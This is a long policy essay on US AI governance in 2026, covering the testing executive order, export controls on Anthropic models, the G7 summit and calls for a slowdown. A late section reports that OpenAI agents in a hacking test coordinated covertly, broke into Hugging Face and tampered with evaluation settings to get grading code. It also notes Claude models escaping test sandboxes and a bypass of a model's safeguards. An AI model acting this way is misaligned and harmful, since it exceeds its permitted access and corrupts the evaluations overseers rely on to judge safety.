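Sacks accepted that the concerns about Mythos were legitimate, but he argued that government approval was "solving a problem that didn't really exist" because Anthropic was already withholding the model. He expected Chinese models to have similar abilities within about six months, and an American review would not affect those. He said the sensible response was to strengthen American computer systems, and he accused "doomers" of using Mythos to build "a permanent new infrastructure in Washington". His argument assumes, though, that every American company would show as much restraint as Anthropic had. Defenders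 also need early access to the strongest models to find flaws in computer systems, and a review process was one way to arrange that.

### Who should do the testing

Officials also fought over which agency would examine the models. On 5 May the Commerce Department's CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements. Within days the announcement was gone from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). A source told Axios that CAISI's staff had been told to take it down and given no reason.

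Cairncross had meanwhile proposed a testing centre under the director of national intelligence, but Commerce officials resisted, according to Uren (2026) in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*. Uren took the phrase "knife fight" from a source in the Washington Post report *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku.

The intelligence agencies had better hackers than CAISI, whose experts do not necessarily have access to classified information about threats. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools. Uren agreed that the agencies should take part but thought they should not control the process, since the NSA has no particular expertise in whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for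 AI' Proposal*, also objected that the agencies would be less accountable than the FDA, which publishes its evaluations and can be challenged in court, while intelligence agencies classify their findings by default. An agency that breaks into foreign networks might also prefer to keep some of the flaws it learns about secret.

### The cancelled ceremony

On the night of Tuesday 19 May the White House began giving industry officials details of a draft order, according to E&E News' *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*. Under the draft, companies could choose to give the government access to certain models for up to 90 days before release. *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on Wednesday that the draft left open what would happen if a model did badly in testing. The same day, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI,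 Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order on Thursday afternoon.

According to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he had postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it". He said the United States was leading China and everybody else, and he did not want to "do anything to get in the way of that lead".

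Sacks had attended briefings that week, and officials believed he supported the order. The evening before the signing, he began to object that a voluntary review could later become compulsory. Officials told Politico that he then called Trump without telling the staff and said the order would slow American companies and help China. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg called Trump as well. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) also cites sources who said all three men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning.

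Musk and Meta both disputed this, according to *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026). Musk wrote, "I still don't know what was in that executive order," and said Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said Zuckerberg's conversation with Trump also came after that decision. Neither denied that the conversations took place, so the disagreement is about a few hours, and only telephone records or Trump himself could settle it. The evidence about Sacks is stronger, because several officials described his call, and a week later he wrote on X that Trump understood unnecessary regulation to be "the biggest threat to innovation in America".

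The delay may have had other causes. One of Axios's sources said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". (*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the second remark to Sacks, but Axios credited it to an unnamed source.) Politico also heard that the top chief executives could not come and were sending deputies, which would have spoiled the photographs. But Trump agreed to a public ceremony on Wednesday and cancelled it on Thursday. A lifelong dislike of regulation cannot explain that change, and what he told reporters closely matched what Sacks had reportedly told him. Sacks's call therefore probably caused the delay. Musk's and Zuckerberg's roles remain uncertain.

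The companies did not stop the order as a group. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for voluntary review, and one senior official claimed that all the companies consulted had agreed to abide by it. Musk's own xAI had signed a testing agreement with CAISI two weeks earlier. Those who objected had allies in the government, including officials at Hassett's own National Economic Council and in Vice President JD Vance's office, according to Semafor. Anthropic's lobbying expenses rose to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, from $360,000 a year earlier, according to Görgen.

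### Bannon's letter and a safety group's poll

Some of Trump's most loyal supporters wanted more regulation than the draft contained. Earlier that week his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from the "Make America Great Again" movement had signed a letter urging Trump to require tests and government approval of powerful models before release. Humans First, a conservative group, organised the letter. Hassett had described roughly this policy, and Wiles had ruled it out.

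On 22 May, the day after the postponement, the Future of Life Institute published a poll of Republican voters in which 79 percent wanted the government to test models before release and 87 percent wanted it to have the power to block those that threatened national security. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI because it fears human extinction, so it had an interest in the result. The poll also didn't ask voters to give up anything in return for safety tests, which made the tests easy to favour. Still, CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule* cites wider polling in which most Americans preferred federal regulation even if it slowed innovation. Early in May, sources had also told Mitchell that officials were worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks before the congressional elections in November.

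Wiles led the effort to revive the order, with Bessent and Cairncross. After the Memorial Day weekend, the options ranged from keeping the 90 days to dropping the review altogether, according to Startmag. An official told WIRED that "resolving the infighting only matters if it gets Trump to yes."

### What changed between the two texts

Trump signed the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in private on 2 June. The one important change from the May draft, which a source leaked for Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30. Some companies had asked for 14. The order also required agencies to consult the standards institute that houses CAISI through Commerce Secretary Lutnick instead of directly, a small gain for him.

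The draft that Sacks helped to stop and the signed order both state that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so the ban on licensing was not a concession won by the phone calls. When Sacks praised the signed order, he pointed out that it expressly forbade a new licensing regime, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). Sean Cooksey, formerly Vance's counsel, wrote in the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Sacks may have won the battle over timing but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

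Under the order, the NSA's director uses a classified test of AI systems' "advanced cyber capabilities" to decide which count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model "to other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, which could be well before the public does, though many news reports described it as ending with public release.

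The shorter period helps a government with few testers by reducing the number of models it has to review at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein, noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. If all six had qualified and each developer had given the full 90 days, the agencies would have had about six models under review at any time. With 30 days, they would have had about two. The change also reduced the time companies would lose to competitors who did not take part.

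The order imposes far more requirements on federal agencies than on companies. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening their own systems, and the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where companies and the government could find and fix software flaws together. A developer that refuses to take part faces no penalty, and officials have no way under the order to stop a release if the tests go badly. Some officials had wanted to make review a condition of government contracts, which would have put some pressure on companies to take part, but the order does not include that condition.

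Allied governments had little influence on the text. European governments were asking for access to Mythos to test their own defences. A source told Axios that people in the industry wondered whether 90 days of American access would keep companies from sharing models with allies' testers. The signed order does not mention allies. On the day Trump signed it, Anthropic gave 150 more organisations in 15 countries access to Mythos, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Officials would now help choose such partners, so future ones might need Washington's approval in practice.

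Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the Associated Press that the NSA director's discretion under the order could let the government "weaponize" the process against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

### Hacking, China and extinction as reasons

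Fear of hacking prompted Trump's order. His administration had spent a year dismissing the idea of reviewing models, but took it up within weeks of seeing Mythos. Hacking is also the only ability that makes a model "covered" under the order. Biden's order had addressed biological weapons and models evading human control as well. Trump's would not cover a model that was excellent at deceiving its developers but mediocre at hacking.

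Trump gave the race with China as his reason for the postponement, and it probably helped to shorten the review. It is hard to say how much, because ordinary commercial difficulties may also have played a part. Several executives told WIRED that their companies might not be ready to share models 90 days ahead. But fear of China was also why the Pentagon officials wanted tighter control and why even Sacks wanted stronger computer defences. Trump eventually signed nearly everything he had said might threaten America's lead.

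The larger retreat, from Hassett's FDA-style review to a voluntary scheme, came between 6 May and the draft of 19 May. Wiles attacked bureaucracy in her post announcing it and did not mention China. The White House reused her phrases about winners and losers, and about deploying "the best and safest tech", in the fact sheet it issued with the signed order. Cabinet officials and the chief of staff thus seem to have settled the main question, whether review would be compulsory, before the phone calls. CSIS gives those calls more weight and sees the order as proof of technology executives' "astonishing sway".

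The danger of AI escaping human control barely appears in the public record of the decision. In the White House "doomer" was an insult, and being "something doomers wanted" counted against the order. One partial exception is Hugo Lowell's report for WIRED that the Treasury was concerned about AI "going rogue". His sources' example was a model accidentally closing out trading positions and crashing the economy, which is a loss of control but far short of human extinction. Safety researchers may have had more influence indirectly. CAISI existed because they had persuaded an earlier administration to test models, and Anthropic, whose founders share many of their fears, chose to withhold Mythos and explain why.

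### Rules that only the companies could read

A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and publish where possible. In his letter, published as the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he cites the race with China as a reason for open testing, arguing that CAISI's published evaluations had exposed weaknesses in the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and so helped American businesses avoid them.

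Over the summer the voluntary scheme became harder to distinguish from a compulsory one. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its newest models. Trump's order had neither created nor limited this power. OpenAI then worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model the same month. Companies deciding whether to volunteer now knew what could happen if they displeased the administration. By mid-July the Cato Institute (2026) was calling the process "supposedly" voluntary.

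The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. On 4 August officials went through a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, but the White House had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). There is good reason to keep the hacking tests themselves secret, because a published test tells attackers what to look for and developers what to train for. There is less reason to hide which models qualify, how long a review takes, or what officials do when they find a danger. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face the month before, and nobody outside the meeting could tell whether the framework covered models that a company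 was still testing on its own computers.

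## The G7 in June 2026: allies cut off from American AI models

The order Trump signed on 2 June gave officials no way to stop a company from releasing an AI model. Ten days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used export law to stop Anthropic from supplying two of its models. Export law restricts what foreigners can obtain, so a worry about one company's safeguards became a dispute with America's closest allies. Their leaders were about to meet Trump in the French resort of Evian for the annual summit of the G7 (the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan).

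### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations that wanted to find and fix software flaws.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg (2026), which saw a copy, reported that the company now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real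 time, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available, and foreign organisations that already had the earlier Mythos Preview could apparently keep using it.

Export lawyers call this kind of document an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department sends one to tell a company privately that certain exports now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never issued one this broad.

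Lutnick relied on a 2018 statute about emerging technologies and a regulation about foreign military intelligence services. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department also counted using a model over the internet as an export, although it had told companies in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to Canadians and Japanese as well. An Anthropic customer with employees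 in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

Officials may have had no other quick way to act. Trump's order had ruled out compulsory licensing for new models, and the administration had spent a year arguing against safety laws that might have given them a more suitable power.

### How serious the danger was

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain why that had become more likely since Tuesday. Amazon had raised the alarm after its researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the models had to stay locked down until America's national security agencies strengthened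 their own systems, which might take a few weeks.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and the flaws minor. It later tested other models, and several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. If that is right, a Chinese spy agency had little to gain from the bypass, so blocking it did little to protect the United States. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make safeguards that nobody can get around, so applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

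Anthropic, which ran these tests, wanted its product back on sale. But it also reported that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, had examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. In the government's favour, Anthropic had predicted that someone would probably find a much wider bypass eventually. An official who had just learned of a small one might reasonably have wanted the models offline while experts checked whether it was the start of something worse. That concern would justify a pause of a few days for all users better than a ban on foreigners, since an American criminal could use the same bypass.

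The company said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications but do not have to approve is-informed letters (S&P Global, 2026). The State Department, which manages relations with allies, therefore had no formal say in an order that cut all of them off.

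Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, asked Kessler about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, which is hard to reconcile with Kessler's account. An administration official told Axios, by contrast, that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The testers may have approved the model before other officials became alarmed, but nobody has published the assessment that Kessler described.

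### Anthropic's quarrel with the administration

Some observers suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon, which had led Pete Hegseth to label the company a "supply chain risk" in February. Until then Claude had been the only AI tool allowed in classified settings. The Pentagon then signed agreements for classified work with seven other companies, including OpenAI and Google, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. By mid-June the Pentagon officially considered Anthropic's technology too dangerous for the government to use, and another department wanted to keep it from foreigners because of the danger.

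Officials singled Anthropic out, which is the best evidence that the quarrel played a part. Anthropic said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, yet OpenAI received no such letter. Just Security saw no clear reason for the difference. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials "were not that seriously spooked by the model" and wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

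However, relations between the White House and Anthropic had been improving for two months. Axios reported in early May that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the Pentagon's label and use new Anthropic models. The complaint about Fable 5 came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's security partners, not from the Pentagon. Two weeks after the letter, officials also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). That request weakens the idea of a purely personal motive, but it was a request rather than an order, and it came after critics had accused the administration of unequal treatment.

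No official has publicly connected the letter to the Pentagon dispute. Amazon's report is enough to explain the alarm, but the dispute may help explain why officials moved so quickly from asking to threatening prosecution. This is an inference. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* says the administration thought the company had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, and officials would more readily believe that of a company they already distrusted.

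### Why the allies wanted both safeguards and access

Allied governments had been asking for closer checks on powerful models since Bletchley, so they had little reason to object when Washington took a danger seriously. Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the risk but described their reaction as "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026).

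The allies also needed the models. Mythos can find weak points in a bank's software before a criminal does, but no European bank had it, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The European Union wanted access at least to study what the model could do. Attackers might soon have a similar model, and American companies would be able to repair their systems before allies without access could.

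Better safeguards do not remove this conflict, because a request to find the flaws in a program looks much the same whether the person asking owns the program or wants to break into it. Anthropic had therefore set Fable 5 to refuse many harmless requests, which made it safer to release but less useful to defenders. The alternative is to give vetted users a less restricted model. Nationality is a poor way to choose those users, because a rule like the one in Lutnick's letter, as written, shuts out a German hospital's security staff and still lets in an American thief.

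On the eve of the summit, Fortune (2026) described worries about the G7's dependence on Chinese supply chains and American AI. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told the magazine that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset".

### What the leaders asked Trump for

Macron, the host, made the most forceful public case. He said he had urged the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself, and he warned that American AI companies could lose value if Washington could cut off their customers' access at any moment. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. France had no frontier lab to match Anthropic, so it could not soon carry out the threat to do without American models. His warning to American companies was more immediate, particularly as Anthropic had just filed confidentially to go public.

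Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, flattered the Americans and appealed to shared interests. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reports that she praised American moves to make companies act responsibly and said that both sides would gain if Europe used the best models. "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected," she told the leaders. An attack that brought down a large European bank could also hurt American banks, so her argument gave Washington a selfish reason to share the models.

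Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, had cited the episode as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, according to The State of AI, a newsletter. But at the summit he accepted that the United States could lead an international effort. Keir Starmer attended for Britain, but the main reports from Evian don't mention him making any request. His government had good reason to make one, because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and the order treated its British staff like any other foreigners.

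The most practical idea was to exempt a list of "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, from the ban. Three diplomatic sources told Reuters that delegates had discussed it, mainly with Lutnick, around the opening dinner. Lutnick could have created such a list with another letter, without waiting for Congress or a treaty. But the allies would have had to concede that Washington decides who may use American AI, and to compete for places on the list. Biden's rule on chip exports had ranked friendly countries in a similar way and offended many of them.

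### Lunch with the lab heads

On 17 June the leaders spent more than two hours at a working lunch with 11 chief executives and other technology bosses. Trump brought Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. He sat next to Sam Altman of OpenAI and opposite Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). France had also invited companies from every G7 country and one from India, which let the smaller AI powers show that they had, or hoped to have, their own industry.

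The leaders did not confront Trump about the ban. Arthur Mensch, the head of France's Mistral, told Politico that it "wasn't addressed head-on" and came up only in a discussion of how much the countries' supply chains depend on one another. According to notes that one participant shared with Politico, speakers mentioned China several times. This gave everyone at the table something to agree on. Macron argued for rules by saying that frontier models must not fall into the hands of an authoritarian regime.

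Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to shape international rules for AI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. The article cites CNBC, which relied on two people who knew about the discussions. One of them said Amodei wanted the coalition to cover "structured access" to frontier models, trade in chips that excluded China, and cooperation against AI-assisted hacking and bioterrorism. Unnamed sources also said Carney agreed that Washington could lead. Altman called on the record for an international forum to set accepted standards for testing and analyse risks impartially, and said AI companies should not shape the technology's future alone.

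The labs' proposals served their own interests as well as the allies'. Amodei was offering to help the government that had taken his best products offline five days earlier, and structured access would have restored his foreign customers. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that common standards would be a "pathway" to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). In other words, countries that joined an American-led system of standards could expect to keep the models.

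Mensch distrusted this. He told Politico that a country can make its companies unassailable abroad "by owning the standards and enforcing them". Mistral sells to customers who fear depending on American suppliers, so he had a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the ban had just given those customers an example of it.

Victor Riparbelli, who runs the British company Synthesia, thought standards were the most realistic thing to agree on, but he also spoke of democracies winning the AI race. In their accounts of the lunch, participants mentioned hacking, biological attacks and China, but not AI escaping human control, even though Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Trump told reporters afterwards that AI was "both great and could be bad" and that America was leading China.

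### What the leaders signed

The summit produced nine statements containing 182 commitments, according to the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto. The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier AI. In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks, including for banks and jobs. They also asked a group of G7 cybersecurity experts to share more information and identify good practice "as appropriate", and encouraged their cybersecurity agencies to talk more. The paragraph does not mention the ban, trusted partners or a coalition, or commit anyone to sharing a model.

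The same document calls on all countries "to avoid arbitrary export restrictions" in a passage on energy and fertiliser during the crisis over the Strait of Hormuz. It does not appear to be a rebuke to Lutnick.

*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) presents the leaders' support for "common standards" in assessing AI models as part of their general cooperation on AI. But the phrase comes from a separate G7 statement on protecting children online, where it refers to standards for measuring AI's effect on "minors' safety".

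Macron told reporters that the G7 would create a platform where democracies could define standards, and officials planned a meeting of ministers in September to work on it. As host, he was describing a conversation, and his announcement went beyond what the leaders had put in writing. Von der Leyen and Macron had a friendly discussion with Trump, but he made no concessions.

### How Anthropic got its models back

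Anthropic and the administration reached the settlement through daily talks. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to the company that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The diplomats at Evian had used the same phrase to mean allies. Lutnick's list consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions.

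He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It presented these as its own commitments, some of which continued earlier work, but Lutnick had cited its promise to cooperate on "protocols and standards and releases" when he relaxed the rules. He wrote on X that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

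No law stops the department from sending another letter. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the result "de facto licensing".

The leaders' appeals at Evian may have added to the pressure on Lutnick, but the reasons he gave concerned Anthropic's safeguards and promises. The order in which users regained access also suggests the allies had little influence. American organisations regained it first, and the general public abroad then got Fable 5, which refuses most of the work cyber defenders need. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with Washington over access to Mythos 5 for its international partners.

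### The search for a permanent arrangement

By early December the United States had apparently not announced any scheme guaranteeing allied governments access to its frontier models. In July a European delegation went to Washington to plan a regular technology dialogue that would cover these models, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). An EU representative said Europe's laws were "not up for negotiation". Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, said trusted partners should help design the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

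Washington's offers to its allies mostly concerned goods. The European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in late June. In August the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). The allies could thus help supply the industry, but they had no promise of access to its best products. A Brookings commentary argued that the June order had damaged the administration's own plan to export American AI, and recommended joint safety reviews through the international network of testing institutes instead.

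A "trusted partner" programme did start, but it was for companies. Members got advanced models before the public did, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported in September that nobody outside the administration understood how to qualify.

Britain, which had the closest testing relationship with the American labs, then lost some of its access. In September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, but Google had done the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The EU's cybersecurity agency received only the older Mythos 5 that week. British officials feared that only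 Washington would get to review frontier AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

Anthropic gave no reason at the time. A likely one emerged on 11 October, when the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the British institute and had now reversed that request. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) repeated the report without confirmation from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. The reversal allowed companies to share their models with Britain but did not require them to. Two days later, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unsettled whether the unpublished American framework barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

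## The United States in autumn 2026: calls for a slowdown and a voluntary accord

In May 2026 Trump postponed a voluntary testing scheme, probably because David Sacks told him it would slow American companies down. By September the heads of several of those companies were publicly asking for a slowdown, and Trump was resisting. They included Elon Musk, whose part in the May postponement is still disputed.

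### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

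On 19 July, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change the evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI #195*. Tampering with an evaluation is arguably worse than the attack on Hugging Face, because companies rely on evaluations to find out whether their models are safe.

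The agents met each of the three conditions for active loss of control to some degree. But OpenAI does not appear to have had trouble stopping them, so the incident falls well short of active loss of control. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". The incident also exposed a gap in the policies that governments had been discussing since Bletchley. The damage happened during a test on a developer's own systems, so a check just before public release would have come too late.

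Other companies had similar problems. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The New York Times had reported in September that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, it should help the state show that the company could have foreseen the attack.

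### What the employees and Amodei asked for

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. This was a smaller request than the 2023 pause letter's call for developers to stop some training for six months, because governments could choose whether to use the tools. The signatories' own shares and salaries depend on the industry's growth. Unlike most outside researchers, they could also withhold their labour, though signing a letter is a much smaller step than resigning.

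Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed him. None of the four slowed down alone, because a company that did so would have lost ground to the other three, to Meta and to the Chinese labs. American competition law also restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, so a private deal to build AI more slowly could lead to legal action against the companies. The US government can solve both problems among American companies, but it needs Beijing's cooperation to slow the Chinese labs.

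In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asked Congress to make frontier labs assess the risks of their models and submit to outside testing. Evaluators would work inside the labs, where they might notice something like the July break-in before the public did. The government would be able to block training that it judged too risky, a power that neither Biden's safety order nor Trump's June order gave it. A lab that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

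That last part, a wait of 60 to 90 days, is aimed at recursive self-improvement. If a lab needs six months to build each new generation, the wait makes the cycle a third to a half longer. If AI then shortens the work to two months, the same wait makes the cycle two to two and a half times as long. The wait therefore has a larger relative effect as development speeds up, without anyone having to adjust it. Its weakness is that somebody must decide when a model counts as "much stronger", and a lab could avoid the wait by releasing a series of small improvements.

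Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan would let training continue unless officials blocked a particular project, which puts him closer to Trump than to the signatories of the 2023 letter.

### Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture"

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry steering the rules meant to restrain it. A company that already employs hundreds of safety staff can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can, so strict rules may protect it from competition. Vance had made much the same argument at the Paris summit in 2025. Anthropic was also selling shares to the public for the first time in the same month as the plan, and a law that made it harder to catch up with the leading companies would have been worth a good deal to its investors.

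Amodei's defenders can reply that his plan covers only frontier labs, not start-ups. Anthropic would be among the first to wait 60 to 90 days, while a competitor some months behind used the time to catch up. A market leader seeking its own advantage would be unlikely to write such a rule. The support of Altman, Hassabis and Musk for the September call is weaker evidence that the plan isn't self-serving than it looks, since all of them run established companies and a group of incumbents can capture a regulator together. They had also endorsed only a general slowdown, two months before Amodei published the details.

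The strength of Sacks's charge of regulatory capture depends in large part on which developers Congress would define as "frontier". If the definition covered only a handful of the largest, the charge would be hard to sustain. If it relied on a fixed computing threshold, the law would reach smaller companies every year as computing became cheaper, and the charge would become more plausible. But the charge is about who profits from a rule, and Amodei could profit from his plan and still be right about the danger.

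### "Exactly where it is"

Trump answered the September call at the United Nations, a week before the accord. Gold (2026) reported in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", by which Trump meant that governments should leave the industry alone. Gold thought the White House and its allies were "lonely" in insisting that American AI must speed up without ground rules from governments, and that even Xi Jinping's position contrasted with Trump's.

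*Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), a critique in the left-wing outlet Truthdig, argues that once an administration treats American primacy in technology as a matter of national security, it can oppose any slowdown of American AI as strategically dangerous. This race framing let Trump refuse the lab heads without disputing their warnings. The argument does not explain why he signed a safety document a week later.

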